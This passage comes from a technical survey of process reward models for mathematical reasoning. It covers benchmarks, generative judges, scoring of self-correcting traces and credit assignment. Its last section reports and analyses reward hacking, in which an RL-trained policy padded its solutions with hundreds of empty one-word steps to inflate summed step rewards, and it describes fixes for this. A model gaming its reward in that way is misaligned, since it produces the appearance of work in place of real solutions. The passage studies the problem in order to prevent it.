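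The other difference is that wrong reasoning more often reaches the right answer on hard problems. This happens in 7 of the 207 flawed solutions on GSM8K and 259 of the 759 on Omni-MATH. A PRM that learned to predict final answers should tend to miss these errors. But even if the PRM with Math-Shepherd labels missed all 259, its accuracy of 4.0% would mean that it found about 30 of the other 500, or 6%, still far below its 46.4% on GSM8K.

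A test of policy shift would keep the problems the same and change only the writer. Two models, A and B, would solve the same problems, and experts would mark the first errors without knowing who wrote what. One PRM isn't enough, however, because B's errors may simply be harder to find. The test also needs a second PRM, which differs from the first only in having trained on B's steps. With invented F1 scores, the result might look like this:

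| | A's solutions | B's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on A's steps | 70 | 54 |
| PRM trained on B's steps | 62 | 58 |

Policy shift explains only part of the 16-point fall in the top row, but a developer couldn't tell that from that row alone. Both PRMs do worse on B's solutions, by 10 points on average, so B's errors are harder to find. The effect of policy shift is the advantage each PRM has over the other on solutions by the model it trained on, which is 8 points on A's solutions and 4 on B's.

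Song, Ma and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this test. It paired two PRMs with two policies, but its main result is about how much the scores varied between runs rather than how often they were right. ProcessBench records which model wrote each solution, so a developer could at least compare a PRM's accuracy across the models that wrote the solutions within one subset. Zheng and colleagues suspect that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels do badly on other models' steps because the labels depend on the model used to produce them, but their results don't separate this effect from that of difficulty.

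ProcessBench probably understates one part of the problem because it divides every solution into similar steps. This helps the experts, but it removes a difference between models that a PRM would face in use. The twelve models that wrote the solutions all date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. A good score shows that a PRM can judge a varied set of fairly ordinary solutions, but it is weaker evidence that the PRM can judge solutions from a policy that has since improved a great deal.

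### Other kinds of error

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) varies the kind of error instead. GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a chosen type of flaw, producing 6,216 test cases in three categories: simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Most of the cases start from the same pool of solutions, so their difficulty and length vary less across error types than across ProcessBench's subsets.

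Simplicity covers steps that are true but unnecessary. In the pen problem, a policy might work out that the pens cost £24, convert this to 2,400 pence and then back to £24. Sensitivity includes missing conditions and traps. A policy might take 10% off without checking that the order is above £20, which gives the right price for eight pens but the wrong one for six.

Soundness covers false statements, contradictions and misapplied theory. One PRMBench problem is to compute (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8). The solution correctly reduces this to sin²(π/8) sin²(3π/8), but the next six steps work with a formula for the sum of two sines when the problem needs their product. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored these six steps between 0.72 and 0.79, hardly lower than the seven sound steps before them, which got 0.77 to 0.88. ReasonEval-7B, another PRM, gave 0.74 to the first of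 the six steps and only 0.21 to a correct substitution earlier in the solution.

PRMBench's main measure combines an F1 score for sound steps with one for faulty steps, and random guessing scores 50. The table shows the average score of 14 open PRMs, the score of the best one, and the score of human volunteers, who marked a smaller sample.

| Flaw | Average PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
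| Redundant step | 50.5 | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Rule from the wrong domain | 56.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| False statement | 61.5 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Confident false statement | 64.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |

(PRMBench contains two very different totals for Skywork-PRM-7B, 65.1 and 36.2. The lower one would take one to three points off each average but leave their order unchanged.)

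PRMs do worst on redundant steps, but this is only partly a failure to generalise. A redundant step is still correct, so a PRM that learned to judge correctness should score it highly. ReasonEval-7B, designed to assess redundancy as well as validity, scored 61.0 on redundant steps, the highest of any PRM, but only 50.1 on circular reasoning.

The sines example has a similar difficulty. The sum formula is a valid identity, and the detour contains no false calculation until its fifth step. PRMBench labels all six steps as wrong because they don't serve the solution. A PRM that flagged only false statements would get several of these steps wrong.

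Missing conditions are a more serious weakness, because a step that ignores a necessary condition is unjustified and can lead to a wrong answer. The 72B PRM scores more than 10 points lower on these than on any error type in the soundness category. Steps with missing conditions often contain no false statement, like the coloured-balls mistake that Lightman and colleagues' PRM failed to catch, so these errors may well persist as a policy improves.

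The sensitivity category has the highest average of the three, at 69.7, but this is misleading because a third of it comes from a test that contains no errors. For that test, Song and colleagues had a different model, QwQ, write several correct solutions to a problem, and the PRMs scored 95.3 on average. This is a small test of whether PRMs recognise sound steps written by a new model, but a scorer can do well on it by accepting everything. MetaMath-13B, a language model prompted as a judge, scored 99.5 on this test and 49.4 overall. Some PRMs also accept most steps, whether sound or faulty. ReasonEval-7B and RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B both accepted about 95% of sound steps but caught only 21% and 13% of faulty ones.

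The subject of a problem seems to affect PRM performance less than the type of flaw does. Song and colleagues made similar tests from problems in biology, chemistry and physics. In the soundness category, the average PRM scored 59.0 in biology and 57.9 in chemistry, compared with 60.0 in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 80.6 in biology and 76.1 in chemistry, both higher than its 73.9 in mathematics. The scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because the science solutions are about half as long as the mathematics ones.

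PRMBench is a limited guide to improving policies because GPT-4o wrote its errors on request, and a policy in training may make different ones. Human checkers reviewed a tenth of the cases and found a reasonable example of the intended flaw in over 92% of those. This makes the labels fairly trustworthy but doesn't show that the flaws are typical of a policy's own errors.

A high score on PRMBench also does not mean that a PRM will choose better answers. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs pick the best of eight solutions written by QwQ, and found almost no relation between the PRMs' ranking on this task and their ranking on PRMBench (a rank correlation of −0.05). The *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored 47.0 on PRMBench, against 65.5 for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, yet its choices were slightly more accurate (74.3% against 73.4%). The ranking for answers is noisy, because there are only seven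 PRMs and their best-of-8 results are within 2.4 points of each other. But the result fits the earlier finding that Monte Carlo labels can help a PRM to predict answers while making it worse at locating mistakes.

### PRMs that write before they judge

A discriminative PRM has to detect errors in a single pass over the text. A generative one can redo the calculation or refer back to an earlier condition before scoring a step, which should help with kinds of error that weren't in its training data.

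She, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *R-PRM* using the labels of PRM800K. They had Llama-3.3-70B write four analyses of each step. Each analysis reviews the previous steps, the source of the step's data, its consistency with earlier steps and its calculations, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the step is correct. They kept the roughly 289,000 analyses whose verdict matched the human label and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to write similar ones.

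They also paired analyses with right verdicts against analyses with wrong ones from the same sets of four. They used these pairs to improve the PRM without new human labels, through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the preferred output in each pair more likely. To score a step, the finished PRM writes ten analyses and averages the probability of "yes" across them.

R-PRM averaged 65.2 on ProcessBench after fine-tuning and 70.4 after preference optimisation. A discriminative PRM trained on the same human labels and from the same 7B base averaged 56.5. The R-PRM paper gives this baseline average as 58.5, which doesn't match the four scores beside it. The larger model that wrote R-PRM's training analyses can't fully explain the improvement, because it scored only 58.0 when prompted as a judge.

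In one example, R-PRM catches an error by writing out its reasoning. The problem is to find the smallest two-digit prime whose digits, reversed, don't form a prime. The solution notes that 19 is prime but never reverses it, then settles on 23 because 32 isn't prime. Each calculation is right, but the answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. Two discriminative PRMs scored the step concerning 23 at 0.99 and 0.86. R-PRM went back over the primes in order and scored it at 0.05.

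R-PRM's advantage over the discriminative PRM on harder problems mostly reflects its higher score on easier ones. Its F1 falls by 20.6 points, from 80.7 on GSM8K to 60.1 on Omni-MATH, while the discriminative PRM's falls by 23.9. On Omni-MATH, R-PRM finds 55.5% of first errors, compared with 29.8% for the discriminative PRM, but it passes only 65.6% of error-free solutions, compared with 86.1%. A policy trained on R-PRM's judgements would therefore have error-free solutions marked wrong far more often.

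On PRMBench, R-PRM scored 66.8 and the discriminative PRM 58.3, both with a threshold of 0.5 for separating good steps from bad ones. She et al. report that the best threshold would have raised the discriminative PRM's score by 8.2 points, to about 66.5, so part of R-PRM's gain may come from the choice of threshold. A developer can find the best threshold only with labels from the new kind of solution. R-PRM's scores change little with the threshold, which is useful when such labels are missing, but on this test the discriminative PRM had learned nearly as much about which steps were better.

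In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of reasoning steps with reinforcement learning and no human step labels. They first taught a policy, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to divide its solutions into coherent chunks. They estimated the policy's probability of success after each chunk from 16 completions. Their best labels come from Setlur and colleagues' effective reward, with a best-of-n prover. The judge, which uses the same base model, writes an analysis of each chunk and then a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label.

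This judge averaged 61.9 on ProcessBench, while a discriminative PRM with the same base model and labels averaged 39.7. The judge's score also fell less as problems became harder, from 72.4 on GSM8K to 52.4 on Omni-MATH, while the discriminative PRM's fell from 55.6 to 28.3.

Reinforcement learning and written analysis both contributed. Xiong and colleagues separated them with a slightly different set of labels:

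| Judge | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, supervised training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written analysis, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved both the 1.5B and 7B models by 10 to 12 points. Writing an analysis added about 13 points for the 7B model but only 2 for the 1.5B one, presumably because the smaller model's analyses are often wrong. Xiong and colleagues also found that the 7B judge fell from 60.5 to 47.9 when its training set contained only slightly more good chunks than bad (56.5% to 43.5%), because it learned to approve too often.

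Monte Carlo labels produce a surprisingly good judge of correctness, given that they measure something else. This is probably because the base model can already do a good deal of mathematics and is prompted to look for explicit errors. Training then rewards ways of analysing a step that reach the right verdict more often than chance, and checking the mathematics properly is one of them. A discriminative PRM writes no analysis, so it may rely more on surface features that happen to correlate with the labels. Xiong and colleagues don't test this explanation.

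The large gains on ProcessBench shrink when the scores are used to improve answers. Xiong and colleagues had the policy rewrite any chunk that the judge rejected, up to five times. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 73.3% to 78.3% with the generative judge and to 76.9% with the discriminative PRM, so the generative judge's 22-point lead in F1 became a 1.4-point lead in accuracy. R-PRM's best-of-8 accuracy over six sets of problems was 49.6%, against 47.7% for the discriminative PRM and 48.0% for majority voting. Generative scoring also takes far more compute. At ten analyses per step, R-PRM generates 90 analyses to score a nine-step solution.

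### Judging ability without step labels

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored 83.5 and 83.7 as judges on ProcessBench, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of QwQ's size, scored only 49.3. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest listed score, 87.9. Feng and colleagues attribute the judging ability of R1 and QwQ to reinforcement learning on final answers, and conclude that explicit PRM training may not be necessary.

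General models compare less well with PRMs at smaller sizes. A 7B Qwen model trained to imitate R1 scored 53.0, while the 7B Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 73.5. Small models still seem to gain a lot from step labels.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with outcome rewards alone and tested it on ProcessBench throughout training. Its F1 rose together with its problem-solving accuracy. On GSM8K and MATH, most of the rise in F1 came within the first 80 training steps, while accuracy grew more gradually. They take this as a sign that the model learns to recognise valid reasoning before it can reliably produce it.

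An early jump could come from the model learning to follow instructions or give its answer in the requested form. Base models often fail to do this, and outcome training can fix it quickly. The published curves don't separate such gains from better judgement. The slower, steady rise on OlympiadBench is harder to explain this way.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether models judge better on problems they can solve. DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself and 69% when it hadn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 73% and 31%. Difficult problems are hard both to solve and to judge, so these differences don't prove that one ability produces the other. In a more direct test, they gave each judge its own solution to refer to. This raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's F1 by 18.8 points but lowered R1's by 2.4, perhaps because R1 already works through the problem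 while judging.

If models do get better at judging steps as they get better at solving problems, a policy could act as its own judge, and its judging would improve as it trained, while a fixed PRM's would not. But a judge with a high F1 on ordinary solutions may still judge the policy's own reasoning poorly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averages 78.3 on ProcessBench, yet Feng and colleagues found it no better overall than majority voting at choosing among R1's and QwQ's solutions. A policy judging itself would also be least accurate on the problems it can't yet solve, where it most needs feedback.

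## What happens when the reasoning backtracks and corrects itself?

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long trace before they answer. The trace may contain trial calculations, checks, abandoned attempts and corrections, so a wrong step does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Most PRMs were trained on solutions that proceed to an answer without backtracking, where a mistake usually makes the final answer wrong.

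Suppose a policy solves the pen problem (eight pens at £3 each, 10% off orders above £20) like this:

1. Eight pens at £3 each come to £24.
2. £24 is more than £20, so the discount applies.
3. Ten per cent of £24 is £4.80.
4. £24 minus £4.80 is £19.20.
5. Wait, £4.80 is 20% of £24. Ten per cent is £2.40.
6. £24 minus £2.40 is £21.60, which is the answer.

A developer could score this trace by judging each step alone, by marking every step from the first error onwards as wrong, or by measuring how much each step changes the policy's chance of reaching the right answer. For the third rule, suppose that chance is 0.90 before step 1 and then changes as shown.

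| Step | Judged alone | Wrong after an error | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | +0.47 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.03 |

Step 5 corrects the error in step 3. The first rule gives this correction the same score as routine arithmetic, and the second gives it the same score as the error. Only the third, Setlur and colleagues' progress measured under the policy itself, ranks it highest. The steps' contributions add up to 0.10, the total rise in the chance of success, so the error and its correction nearly cancel out.

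### Error monotonicity

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the second rule formally. Let yₜ be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they don't, which reverses the usual PRM labels. Then

yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ

Adding steps to a flawed prefix cannot make it correct, so a solution is wrong if any of its prefixes is. They call this error monotonicity. They label prefixes because later steps inherit an error, so it is unclear what it would mean for those steps to be correct on their own.

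The rule fits ordinary solutions such as the original four-step pen solution, in which the policy never corrects its mistake. It also allows training without step labels, because it implies that a solution contains an error exactly when its final answer is wrong. Jia and colleagues' PRM predicts an error probability for every prefix. They take a weighted average of these probabilities that favours the highest, and train the PRM so that this average predicts whether the final answer is wrong. The PRM averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 38.1 for the best of the other methods they trained from the same 7B model.

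After a correction, the labels are still literally true, since the six steps do contain an error. But they misdescribe the argument, because the answer of £21.60 follows from steps 1, 2, 5 and 6, none of which depends on the wrong discount.

Training from final answers also mislabels errors that are later corrected. Because the pen trace ends in the right answer, the method treats every prefix as error-free, including the one that ends with the slip. Jia and colleagues simulated this kind of mislabelling by replacing some sound solutions in a training set with flawed ones still labelled as sound. Replacing 20% lowered the average F1 of a 4B model from 64.3 to 62.0. The loss is small, but corrected errors could easily appear in more than 20% of a reasoning model's successful traces.

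A PRM can also learn to follow the rule. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents one whose scores drop at the first error and stay low until the end. The paper counts this as an advantage over a PRM whose scores may rise again after a fatal mistake, which is fair for the ordinary solutions it shows. On the pen trace, however, the same behaviour would score the correction as low as the error.

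Taking the minimum step score has this effect even if the PRM judges every step perfectly. The pen trace scores 0 whether the policy stops at £19.20 or goes on to £21.60. On a harder problem, a policy might try a substitution, reach a contradiction and therefore switch methods. One faulty step in the abandoned attempt would determine the score of the whole trace, however good the final argument was.

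Scoring a trace by its lowest step score becomes less reliable as the trace gets longer. The PRM800K-trained model accepts about 99.1% of sound steps on GSM8K. At that rate, a PRM would pass only about 16% of sound 200-step traces if its false alarms were independent.

The mean avoids both problems but is too lenient. With perfect step scores, the pen trace gets 0.75 if it stops at the wrong answer and 0.83 if it continues to the right one. Two true but irrelevant steps would have raised the mean as much as the correction did. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) ranked models by their average PRM score and by a stricter measure that penalises the first error. The weakest model's score was about 52% below the best model's on the strict measure but only 23% below on the average.

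### Labels that allow for recovery

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) replaces the second rule with two others for long traces. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach counts as correct. The steps in the pen trace then get the labels 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

*PRISM* (2026) prompts a judging model with a similar rule, telling it to mark a later step as wrong only if it depends on a wrong step. But under the same prompt, the judge can approve a solution only if every step is correct and moves the solution forward. The judge could therefore mark the correction in step 5 as correct and still have to reject the trace.

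Jia and colleagues suggest scoring only the part of the reasoning that still stands. They represent this as a graph, with a node for each premise or conclusion and arrows showing what follows from what. Step 5 deletes the nodes for £4.80 and £19.20 and adds one for £2.40. Errors remain monotonic as long as the graph only grows, but the predicted error probability can fall when a step deletes something, and that fall would be the credit for the correction.

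They haven't tested this. It would also require a reliable way to tell what the policy has withdrawn, which is easy in the pen trace but harder when a policy switches methods without indicating whether it still relies on the earlier results.

A policy's correction can be mistaken, as when it writes "wait" and then abandons a sound step. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) therefore uses a scoring prompt that instructs a judge to find each reflection and check whether the earlier step was wrong before rating the reflection.

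Reflection often doesn't correct anything. *First Try Matters* (2025) split models' reasoning at the first candidate answer and found that what came after mostly confirmed that answer. Training on traces with more reflection did help, but mainly because the models' first answers were right more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models correct themselves more often than other models do, but that self-correction isn't among the behaviours most associated with right answers.

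Frequent backtracking can also be a bad sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B generated for 60 AIME problems. It treats occasional self-correction as part of healthy reasoning, and substantial, recurrent backtracking that clusters towards the end of a trace as more worrying. A PRM that scored every reflection highly would reward both patterns.

Scoring by contribution deals with empty reflection better, because checking a right answer hardly changes the chance of success. *OPERA* (2026) applies a version of this in reinforcement learning. A reflection counts as productive only if it contains a word from a fixed list and makes the reference answer more probable under the model. With n productive reflections, the reward is

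tanh(n/τ)

where τ is a constant. If τ is 2, the reward is 0.46 for one productive reflection, 0.76 for two and 0.96 for four, so long chains of reflection gain little. But the count includes only improvements. A policy that makes an error and then fixes it can earn a reward that it would have missed by getting the step right the first time, whereas the contributions in the pen example would have cancelled.

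Contribution also becomes less informative about individual steps as a policy gets better at catching its own mistakes. If the policy almost always notices an arithmetic error, its chance of success might fall from 0.95 to 0.93 at step 3 and return to 0.95 at step 5. A PRM would struggle to learn such small differences. Xie and colleagues found that the same ability in a completer produces wrong Monte Carlo labels.

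ProcessBench can't show which PRMs handle recovery well, because a PRM that flagged step 3 of the pen trace would get full credit whatever score it gave step 5. New PRM papers, including one by Jia and colleagues and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, still rely on ProcessBench. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) comes closer with DeltaBench, which tests PRMs and prompted judges on human-annotated long traces from reasoning models. The paper warns that the annotation is expensive and that a fixed set of traces may not keep up with new models.

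### Ordinary PRMs on long traces

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested existing PRMs on the output of reasoning models, which consists of a long, loosely organised trace followed by a tidy final response. The test used 1,000 problems from s1k, a human-curated training set, with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini thinking model. Each trace's score was the average of the scores Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B gave its paragraphs.

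The two models' score distributions overlapped heavily, though R1's traces scored somewhat higher on average. The distributions were easier to tell apart when the PRM scored only the final responses. Zou and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs are often poor at separating good traces from bad ones. The overlap is weak evidence for that, because the comparison groups traces by model rather than by whether their reasoning was sound, and the scores of two equally good models should overlap.

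Their second test is more informative. They had several PRMs rank 59,000 Gemini traces, took the top 1,000 from each ranking, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each set. The table shows the resulting models' accuracy on 500 MATH problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

| Source of the 1,000 training traces | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.4 | 34.8 |
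| Math-Shepherd PRM | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| The same 72B PRM, scoring final responses only | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| Human curation (s1k) | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 84.8 | 47.5 |

The existing PRMs did worse than human curation, as Zou and colleagues stress. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM was no better than random choice, but the 72B PRM beat random choice easily and came within nine problems of human curation on MATH and four on GPQA-Diamond. It gained four more problems on MATH and three on GPQA-Diamond when it scored only the final responses, so the best existing PRM seems to have lost only a little by scoring traces. The test is indirect, though, because ranking traces from different problems may favour easy problems over good reasoning.

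### How ReasonFlux-PRM works

Zou and colleagues then trained their own PRM on about 10,000 traces paired with final responses. The training target for each step combines three scores. Alignment measures how similar the step is in meaning to the corresponding step of the final response. Quality is a judgement of the step's logic by a strong language model such as GPT-4o. Coherence compares the step's similarity to the previous step with its similarity to steps from unrelated traces. The target is a weighted average in which each weight depends on the scores themselves:

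target = Σₖ wₖrₖ, where wₖ = exp(rₖ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

The highest of the three scores therefore gets the most weight, which can hide an error. The slip in step 3 of the pen trace is on topic, and the final response would probably also contain a step about 10% of £24. Suppose the slip gets 0.9 for alignment, 0.7 for coherence and 0.1 for quality. The target is then 0.67, even though the judge found the step wrong. Conversely, a sensible attempt that doesn't appear in the final response gets a low alignment score. Zou and colleagues added the quality score partly to avoid penalising such steps too heavily.

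A second target covers the trace as a whole. A model such as GPT-4o extracts the trace's general strategy, and another model tries to solve the problem several times by following it. The target is the fraction of those tries that succeed. An abandoned approach in the trace need not lower this score if the strategy that replaced it works.

The PRM takes the final response as part of its input when it scores a step. This helps it judge with hindsight which attempts mattered, but it means the PRM can't guide a search through an unfinished trace.

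As the table shows, traces chosen by ReasonFlux-PRM-7B led to 30 more solved problems on MATH and 12 more on GPQA-Diamond than the human-curated ones did. When Zou and colleagues cut the weight of the trace-level score from 1.0 to 0.1, accuracy on MATH fell from 84.8% to 81.2%, so both kinds of score seem to have helped.

ReasonFlux-PRM was also used in reinforcement learning. Its step scores were averaged, added to the trace-level score and mixed with the outcome reward. Because this produces one reward for the whole solution, a correction doesn't get a reward of its own. For a 7B Qwen model trained to imitate R1, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 56.3% with outcome rewards alone, 58.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B added and 61.3% with ReasonFlux-PRM added.

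Adding the older PRM raised the average by 2.2 points for the R1-style model but only 0.8 points for an ordinary 7B Qwen model. If long traces were the main obstacle for older PRMs, we would expect the R1-style model to gain less. The test used averaged scores and kept the outcome reward, so it shows only that an older PRM can still be useful on long traces, even if it scores many individual steps badly.

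### Choosing among a reasoning model's answers

A PRM has less room to help when a policy is already strong. Feng and colleagues took up to 64 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 and compared three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, picking the solution with the highest minimum step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, and having each model judge its own solutions.

For QwQ on AIME 2024, majority voting and the PRM both reached 86.7% with 64 samples, and self-judging reached 90.0%. AIME has 30 problems, so the difference is a single problem. Adding AIME 2025 and the 18 problems of CNMO 2024, a Chinese competition, gives these totals out of 78:

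| Method, with 64 samples | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64 | 64 |
| Self-judging | 66 | 66 |
| At least one solution is right | 73 | 72 |

The last row shows the most that any selection method could achieve. The PRM falls nine problems short of that limit for QwQ and eight short for R1. Self-judging gained two problems for each model, too few to establish that it is better.

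Feng and colleagues suggest that existing PRMs may not fit the way these models reason. Another possible cause is the use of the lowest step score, the rule most likely to penalise an abandoned attempt. They don't report results with the mean or the last step's score, so either a poor PRM or a poor way of combining its scores could explain the result.

Self-judging failed on some problems. On one CNMO problem, QwQ accepted 55 of its 64 solutions as correct, but only 2 of those were right. It had produced 3 right solutions in all, so a solution it accepted was slightly less likely to be right (3.6%) than one picked at random from all 64 (4.7%).

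R1 solved the same problem in 19 of 64 attempts (29.7%). It accepted 39 of its solutions, of which 10 (25.6%) were right, so its judgements were also slightly worse than random choice. Its precision was higher than QwQ's because more of its solutions were right to begin with. Feng and colleagues instead take the higher precision as a sign that stronger models judge themselves more reliably.

Self-judging looks a little better across all the listed hard problems. Of QwQ's solutions, 2.3% were correct overall, compared with 3.4% of the ones it accepted. For R1, 11.9% were correct overall, compared with 18.3% of the ones it accepted. Both models accepted only about a third of their own correct solutions, and most of the solutions they accepted were wrong. A policy that used these judgements as its only reward on such problems would therefore mostly be rewarded for wrong solutions.

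### Scoring whole thoughts

Lines and paragraphs are awkward units for a long trace, because a single idea may run over dozens of them or change halfway through one. DeepSeek also reported that a step was hard to define. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative PRM to judge steps first, then merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into longer units called thoughts. In the pen trace, steps 1–2 form a correct thought, steps 3–4 a wrong one, and steps 5–6 another correct one.

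He and colleagues use a general model, Qwen3-32B, as their PRM, and prompt it without further training. For a solution with the right answer, the PRM looks for places where the policy writes that it made a mistake, traces each mistake back to its source, and judges the steps in between. It doesn't try to solve the problem itself. They count the reflective steps as correct so that training doesn't discourage self-correction.

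For a solution with the wrong answer, the PRM instead compares the trace with the final response. It splits the penalty among the thoughts that the response uses and doesn't penalise the rest, since an abandoned attempt might have led to the right answer.

The rewards for a right solution depend on how often the policy solves the problem. Each correct thought before the last earns +r and each wrong one −r, where

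r = α × (the fraction of the policy's solutions to this problem that are right)

and α is a constant. The last thought earns only the outcome reward R, which is the solution's reward minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The training signal for any part of the trace is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. For the three thoughts in the pen trace, this gives r − r + R = R, then −r + R, then R. The failed attempt therefore gets a weaker signal than the rest, while the correct thoughts get what they would have got from the outcome reward alone.

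With α = 0.5 and eight solutions per problem, the signals are:

| Right solutions out of 8 | Correct thoughts | Wrong thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.50 |

When the policy seldom solves a problem, training reinforces a failed attempt within a successful trace almost as strongly as the rest of the trace. Once the policy solves the problem nearly every time, training discourages the failed attempt. This seems sensible because exploration matters more while the policy is still looking for a method that works.

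He and colleagues tested the method on 1.5B and 7B Qwen models trained to imitate R1. The smaller model's average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 48.1% to 50.1% after 140 training steps, while their own run with outcome rewards alone reached 49.6% after 850. The larger model's average rose from 63.8% to 67.2% after 214 steps, compared with 65.3% after 400 steps with outcome rewards alone.

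These numbers probably overstate the gain in efficiency. He and colleagues discarded solutions that received no process reward, so the 140 steps don't count many solutions that the policy wrote and the PRM assessed. This also changed the training data by removing correct solutions with no wrong thoughts, which earn no process reward. Training on the same remaining solutions with outcome rewards alone would show how much the thought-level rewards contribute. He and colleagues also chose the 140-step version of the smaller model after seeing its results on the AIME problems used for evaluation.

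Weaker PRMs worked almost as well. The 1.5B policy averaged 51.6% across four benchmarks with Qwen3-32B as the PRM, 51.3% with Qwen3-4B and 51.1% with Gemma-3-12B, up from 49.3% before training. This is promising for a policy that keeps improving, because the PRM may not need to match its ability.

The judge can be less capable because it relies on the policy to flag its own errors. If the policy makes two mistakes that cancel out and flags neither, the whole trace counts as one correct thought. He and colleagues also report that their chain of prompts gives unstable results, and that when a solution is wrong, the method penalises sound steps along with faulty ones whenever the final response uses both.

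## How do policies gain reward by adding, merging or dropping steps?

A PRM scores each step, but reinforcement learning also needs a rule that turns those scores into a training signal for everything the policy wrote. Researchers call this credit assignment. With a bad rule, a policy can learn bad behaviour even if the PRM scores every step sensibly.

The standard rule adds up the rewards. The total from a given step to the end of the solution is that step's return:

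Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the PRM's score and γ is a discount factor, equal to 1 or slightly less. Training makes a step more likely when its return is higher than expected.

Suppose a policy solves a problem in five useful steps, and the PRM gives each of them 0.9, for a sum of 4.5. The policy then adds twenty empty steps, such as "Let us now continue", which get 0.3 each. That is a reasonable score for filler, but the extra steps raise the sum to 10.5 and lower the minimum from 0.9 to 0.3.

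Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't solve the problem. If the developer subtracts 0.5, each empty step scores −0.2, and adding the empty steps lowers the total from 2.0 to −2.0. But restating a useful step still adds 0.4. A difficult step that the PRM scores at 0.4 now lowers the total by 0.1, so the policy gains reward by leaving it out.

When the reward is the minimum of the step scores, a policy can raise it by dropping the step that scores worst, because removing a step never lowers the minimum of the remaining scores.

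### Padding with one-word steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of padding in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH. The policy earned a reward for a correct final answer, plus the PRM's score for every step. The PRM was trained on hard Monte Carlo labels, produced using the method from *Math-Shepherd*.

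During training, the solutions grew longer and the number of steps rose sharply. In one problem, the policy had to find the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, and so on. Its solution starts with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 although no formula appears. Later steps are just an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing", and score between 0.12 and 0.20. The first five steps contribute 4.78 of the total return of 146.42, so if the rest averaged 0.15, there were more than 900 of them.

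The PRM clearly overrated the opening steps, but it gave the one-word steps low scores. Those one-word steps increased the reward only because the reward formula summed the step scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues weighted a correct answer at 5 and each step score at 1, so 39 steps scored at 0.13 each added 5.07 to the reward, slightly more than a correct answer did.

### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two changes to the step rewards. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

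r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

A step can then lose reward but never gain any. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with K steps,

r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, r′ₖ = rₖ for k = K − 1, and r′ₖ = 0 for k = K

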